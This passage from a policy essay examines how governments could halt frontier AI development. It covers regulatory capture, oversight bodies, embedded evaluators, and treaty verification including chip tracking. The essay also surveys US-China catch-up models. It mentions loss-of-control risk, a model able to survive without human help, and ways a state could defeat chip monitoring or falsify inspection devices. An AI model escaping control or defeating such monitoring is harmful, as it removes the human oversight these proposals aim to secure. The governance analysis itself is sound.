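Companies can also hire government insiders. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, calls this "a clear conflict of interest" and asks what would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information. She does not accuse him of having done so.

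Companies that want regulation have an interest in its details. Anthropic supported state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record, including several decisions that had cost it money. A legislator with few staff may still start from a draft like this because it is already written.

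Large groups do sometimes win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that an energetic campaigner can act for a public that would never organise itself. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, about dangerous cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologise before a Senate committee, and Congress passed a car safety law within the year. Olson's theory also helps explain why opponents of data centres do so well. The residents of one street are a small group with a lot at stake, and the developer can build elsewhere, whereas supporters of a halt have no comparable small group to organise.

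### Congress closed its own technology office

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technologies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised the office, which produced about 750 reports. Some of them annoyed powerful people. President Reagan had promised to pursue something very like a near-perfect defense against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, a future defense secretary, wrote a paper for the office concluding that such a defense was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy.

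The Office of Technology Assessment had a budget of about $22 million and fewer than 200 staff in 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding it. The Republicans considered the office slow and thought other bodies could do its work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House tried to provide $6 million for this, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

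Congress still has the Congressional Research Service and an auditor, the Government Accountability Office. In 2019 the auditor set up a science and technology team, which now has more than 100 people and has published assessments of generative AI. Neither body routinely tests frontier models. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department do that in the United States, and the AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release in Britain. These testing agencies all belong to the executive, so a legislature that suspects the executive of being too close to an AI company has to ask the executive for the facts.

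More experts would not settle a question that divides leading researchers, and they would be too slow if they worked like the old office, which took one to two years to complete a full assessment. In 18 months, the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would grow 32-fold. A modern office would be more useful for short, practical questions, such as whether a bill's definition of superintelligence covers a chess program. It would also need a legal right to see what Anthropic redacted, because otherwise its experts would have only the public reports.

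### When a state needs its citizens less

Oversight could become even weaker if governments depend on AI for their income and security. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government funded by workers' taxes has to keep those workers educated, healthy and reasonably content, but some governments funded by oil neglect their people because the money arrives anyway. Drago and Laine expect that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people.

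*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument beyond money. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, citizens gradually lose their bargaining power, even without an AI rebellion. Amodei raises a similar worry about force in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that an automated army of drones could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to refuse.

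A government that gets its revenue and power from AI development would find it hard to order a halt, because it would lose the source of both. Voters would also find it harder to force a halt.

The comparison with oil has weaknesses. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one of the world's most democratic countries. The United States was also a stable democracy when it developed AI, so existing institutions may matter more than the source of the money. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian, though other researchers disagree.

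Pensioners are another counterexample. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old, and that nobody knows whether elections would still influence governments if hardly anyone were needed for anything.

This worry is mostly about the future, because the American government still depends on taxes from workers. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of its revenue, and corporate taxes about 11%. If Drago and Laine are right, voters who want the power to restrain AI should use their influence while they have it.

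### A power to halt AI could be abused

Making the government stronger would also create a danger. Officials who could halt AI would have power over some of the richest companies in the world and over a technology that people use to speak, work and organise. They could use that power to favour one company over another, as Conner fears they might with releases, or to punish a critic.

In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told his aides that the newspaper would have trouble renewing its television stations' licenses. Allies of Nixon then challenged the licenses of two stations in Florida. The *Post* kept both licenses, but its share price fell by about half while the challenges were pending.

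An AI regulator could do similar harm by being slow. Suppose a minister must approve each new model, and two companies apply on the same day. One has criticised her in public. Her officials approve its competitor's model in two weeks but spend eight months asking the critic for more tests. If METR's trend holds, the length of tasks that the best models can complete grows almost fivefold in that time, so the critic's model is out of date by the time it is approved. A judge might still find each request for another test reasonable.

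Judges have disagreed about whether Hegseth's blacklisting of Anthropic was retaliation for its opinions, and Lutnick never published his reasons for the June directive. Anyone who thinks those actions were abuses has reason to hesitate before giving the same officials a broader power.

A halt could also concentrate control of AI. If it exempted the armed forces, the government would have the only lawful frontier programme. A strict halt also needs intrusive enforcement. Barnett suggests that inspectors might track AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work, and a government that wanted to watch its critics could use such a system to do so.

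Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only for four kinds of danger: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism. But each safeguard gives a company something to dispute while its model keeps running, which Calvin disliked about Anthropic's draft bill. How strong the safeguards should be depends on which mistake seems worse. A wrongful two-month halt would cost a great deal of money, but failing to stop a dangerous model could do far more harm. That favours letting the government halt a model quickly while making it hard to extend the halt.

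### Which remedies have worked?

A legislature could save time by writing a trigger into law, so that a halt begins automatically when a model passes a certain test. The halt could then take effect even if legislators failed to act, but a later majority could still undo it. In 2011, Congress passed automatic spending cuts that were meant to be unpleasant enough to make both parties agree on a better budget. They failed to agree, and the cuts began in 2013 as the law required. Congress then loosened the spending limits four times over the next six years.

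Companies can escape their own triggers even more easily. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Calvin complains that the latest version of the company's safety policy dropped commitments to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Somebody also has to decide when a model has met a trigger's condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone outside the company should therefore decide whether a legal trigger has been met.

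Abuse is harder when the government publishes its reasons for an order and courts can review it, and this doesn't have to delay an urgent order. The grounding of the 737 MAX and the drilling moratorium both took effect before any judge reviewed them. A judge can read any secret evidence in private.

An expiry date also helps if the order ends by default. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, by contrast, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can in practice end it only with a veto-proof majority. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. If a halt instead lapsed after 90 days unless Congress voted to extend it, a president could act quickly but could not alone keep an industry closed. However, a Senate filibuster could then block an extension that most members supported, unless the law guaranteed a simple majority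 vote.

Independent inspectors would reduce the companies' control over information. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic also provided computers and office space, and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. These terms improve on those of METR's earlier review, but Anthropic can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, as the redactions in November show.

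Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that it can be frank with the company, but the objection about authority is correct, because METR could only publish a warning if it found something alarming.

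Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors can fail despite their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had spotted serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would need the authority to stop a training run themselves, and their superiors' support when they used it.

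Whistleblower protection is better supported by evidence, at least for fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases. In industries without such rewards, they exposed 14%.

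Whistleblower laws are harder to apply to AI because most protect people who report a violation, and a dangerous training run may break no law. California's SB 53 goes further by protecting some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. METR is neither, so the law might not protect a researcher in Korbak's position. A better law would also let employees speak freely to approved evaluators.

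Citizens' assemblies address the problem that ordinary people have little reason to study a complicated issue. Organisers choose members by lot, balance the group by age, sex and region, and give it time to question experts before it votes. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, a step most politicians had avoided for decades. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

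France had less success with its 150-member climate convention. President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but his government rejected some and weakened others. The members later rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Unlike the Irish recommendation, the French proposals did not go to the voters. The United States has no national referendum, so the proposals of an American assembly on AI would go to Congress and need 60 votes in the Senate.

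## Would one country's halt work, and for how long?

A halt passed by Congress would bind only the people and companies that American law can reach. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

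How much one democracy could slow AI by halting alone depends on which developers and suppliers it has. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but if Britain banned its work, Google could continue in California. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could therefore slow frontier AI much more by stopping ASML's exports than by banning training at home. The United States has most of the developers and chips, so a halt there would have the largest effect.

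### Would the work move abroad?

A ban that applied only on American soil would be easy to escape, because American companies are building large data centres abroad, for example in Abu Dhabi. Congress would have to apply the ban to American companies and citizens wherever they work, as it does with sanctions.

Researchers could still leave and join foreign companies. In 2001, while Washington was deciding whether to restrict public money for embryonic stem cell research, the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England. But a stem cell biologist can work in any well-equipped laboratory, whereas a frontier AI researcher needs tens of thousands of chips. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI systems they could identify, and China about 15%, though those systems probably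 made up only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Barnett agrees that most AI chips are in American data centres, but notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A later American halt could therefore leave researchers with more places to go.

### How long would it take China to catch up?

Estimates of how far China trails in AI differ. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. Both could be right, because a few percentage points on a test can take months to gain.

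Some of China's progress depends on America's, so neither figure shows what would happen if the United States stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. It gets the latter through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would soon have nothing better to copy.

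The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this effect with a leading country and a follower. Suppose the follower is six steps behind and advances one step a month, 0.8 by learning from the leader and 0.2 through its own research. If the leader halted, the follower would catch up in six months at that speed, but it would need about 12 because it has less to learn as the gap closes. When it is three steps behind, for example, it gains only 0.4 steps a month from the leader, so it advances 0.6 in total.

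Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had proposed a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about 12. Gan then calculated that both figures would hold if 81% of the follower's initial progress came from learning from the leader. If Chinese developers depend less on American work than that, they would catch up after a halt in closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate.

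Once China caught up, it would have to continue without a leader to learn from. In Gan's model, a follower's own research moves at about 13% of the speed the leader could manage from the same point. A halt by the United States alone could therefore delay superintelligence by much more than a year. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence might think the delay worthwhile, while someone who mainly fears Chinese supremacy would want to restart before China caught up.

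Gan also estimates how the chance of an AI catastrophe changes if countries that pause continue their safety research.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

In this model, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without the follower's cooperation, but needs that cooperation to pause for longer. These results are not forecasts, because Gan started from a scenario in which an unrestrained race is very dangerous and assumed that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field would end the danger for everyone. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

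### Could a halted country slow the others?

A country that halts can try to keep others from catching up by denying them chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Voters in these three democracies and in a fourth, the Netherlands, have some influence over the supply. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so China could not quickly replace all of these suppliers.

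Export controls cannot take back chips already sold, though, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. A halt at home would also make the controls harder to maintain, because Nvidia would lose orders from some of its largest customers and would press the government to let it sell those chips elsewhere.

### Setting an example

A halt might also make rivals less eager to race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that foreign governments may fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival. A government racing out of that fear would have less reason to continue if the United States stopped and could prove it.

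Past unilateral halts to weapons work had mixed results. In June 1963, President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the test ban treaty followed within two months. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, President Reagan continued American tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in 1987.

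Kennedy's offer was the easiest to defend at home because he could withdraw it if the Soviet Union kept testing. An American president could halt AI development for six months and offer to extend the halt if China stopped too. The threat to restart would be strongest at the beginning, while the United States was still clearly ahead.

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when halting is in a country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find that the answer depends mainly on how bad each government thinks losing control would be compared with the value of winning. If both think it would be bad enough, each will halt whatever the other does. If neither thinks so, both will race. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint halt but hesitate because each fears the other will cheat. The leader may also halt while the follower races on for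 a chance to overtake, as opponents of a unilateral halt expect.

Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The model shows that a race is not inevitable, but it does not measure how frightened either government is.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments that later want to restrain AI will still be able to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. He has in mind a regime close to the treaty proposed by Scher and other colleagues there. Governments would limit training and research, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and check one another's compliance.

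He sorts the developments that could defeat such a regime into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of hardware | People find ways to defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Weaker compute thresholds | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less computation |
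| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help |
| Weaker political support | AI companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody will punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between countries change | |

Political obstacles are the easiest to undo, at least in principle, because a new government can accept inspectors that the previous one refused. Researchers, however, cannot unlearn a better algorithm, and nobody can prove that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted.

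These are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, and he says nobody knows where the points of no return are. His advice to act early suits an institute that wants a halt, but most of his recommendations would also be useful to a government that never ordered one. He wants governments to track existing chips, require location reporting from new ones, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and make developers report dangerous capabilities.

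### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Algorithmic progress is the clearest reason a halt might work only for a limited time. At the rates Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so after two years it is between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original amount.

Suppose training a model today takes 10²⁶ operations, or about 80 days on 36,000 chips. The table shows what an equally capable model would need two years later.

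| | Today | After two years, falling 3 times a year | After two years, falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Chips for an 80-day run | 36,000 | 4,000 | 10 |

After a little over four years at the slower rate, developers could train this model within the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. At the faster rate, they could do so after less than 14 months, and after two years they would need so few chips that inspectors could not reliably find them.

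If governments kept lowering the threshold to compensate, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Limits on research would slow the decline, but a country that halted alone could restrict only its own researchers. Foreign scientists would keep making its threshold less useful.

Scher and colleagues use the slower rate, a factor of three, but warn that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

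### The proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement because neither would stop for long without the other. They think that even a halt by both would last only a couple of years before another country caught up, so the two would need nearly every other country to join. The two countries could offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on countries that refused.

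The treaty relies on several kinds of checks:

- Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, compulsory reports and whistleblowers.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Officials would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.
- Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips, at least until reliable devices could tell training from ordinary use.
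- Governments would interview researchers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

These checks have gaps. Smuggled chips lack accurate paperwork, governments may keep inspectors out of military sites, and a determined state might make the monitoring devices give false readings. Scher and colleagues rely on overlapping methods so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

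The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can count on it being enough. They suggest starting with modest steps, such as exchanging information, because few governments would accept the whole treaty at once.

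Gan's model suggests that such a treaty would become harder to enforce over time. He assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarted, the faster it would catch up. Reaching the leader's frozen position would take 12 months if the country restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the treaty, but too late if it began a year in.

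With the costs and benefits that Gan chose, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, and doubling it would prevent an agreement. Gan admits that no evidence supports some of the values in the model, so the exact durations mean little. But the results show why the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause would need cheap, fast monitoring. A treaty that also limited the production of new chips would give inspectors more time.

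### What nuclear treaties can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections although they deeply distrusted each other. Under a 1987 treaty, each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The 1991 START treaty let them visit each other's missile bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals can accept this much scrutiny when they think the alternative is worse.

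AI would be harder to inspect than long-range missiles, which were large, had one purpose and belonged to the armed forces. The same small chip can train a forbidden model or answer a student's questions, and most data centres belong to private companies with trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for inspecting private sites, because its inspectors visit private chemical plants, including some in China and the United States.

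Countries can also tolerate less cheating on an AI halt than on nuclear arms control. When each superpower had thousands of warheads, ten hidden ones would not have changed who won a war. A single hidden training run might be enough to build a superintelligence.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is one of the most successful environmental agreements. But factories in eastern China began releasing a banned gas around 2013, and scientists did not publish evidence of new production until 2018. China then closed the factories, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could survive a five-year delay, but in Gan's model an AI treaty could fail after a delay of much less than a year.

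China also never joined the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

### Governments that do not answer to voters

Americans have no vote over China's leaders, so they can influence China mainly through their own government. That government can offer things China wants, such as access to chips or proof that American laboratories have stopped. Citizens who want a treaty therefore have to persuade their leaders both to impose a halt and to make China an offer.

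Private citizens have occasionally dealt with such governments directly. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists installed the first ones within months. The project showed that monitoring on Soviet soil was possible, although the two governments had not agreed on it. It worked because Gorbachev allowed it. AI researchers who wanted to test monitoring methods in China would also need permission from Xi's government.

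China's leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI, since a system nobody controls would threaten the Communist Party's power as well as everyone else's safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind gains from slowing the one ahead. American negotiators could test Xi's sincerity by asking what inspections he would accept.

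### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade talks in September 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed that week to create a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

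By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could help with a later treaty, which would require the two sides to agree on which models are dangerous.

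Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A military could follow that rule and still train ever more powerful models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules at the summit, and that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations.

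The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Dialogue's first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research but does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a country to stop training a model.
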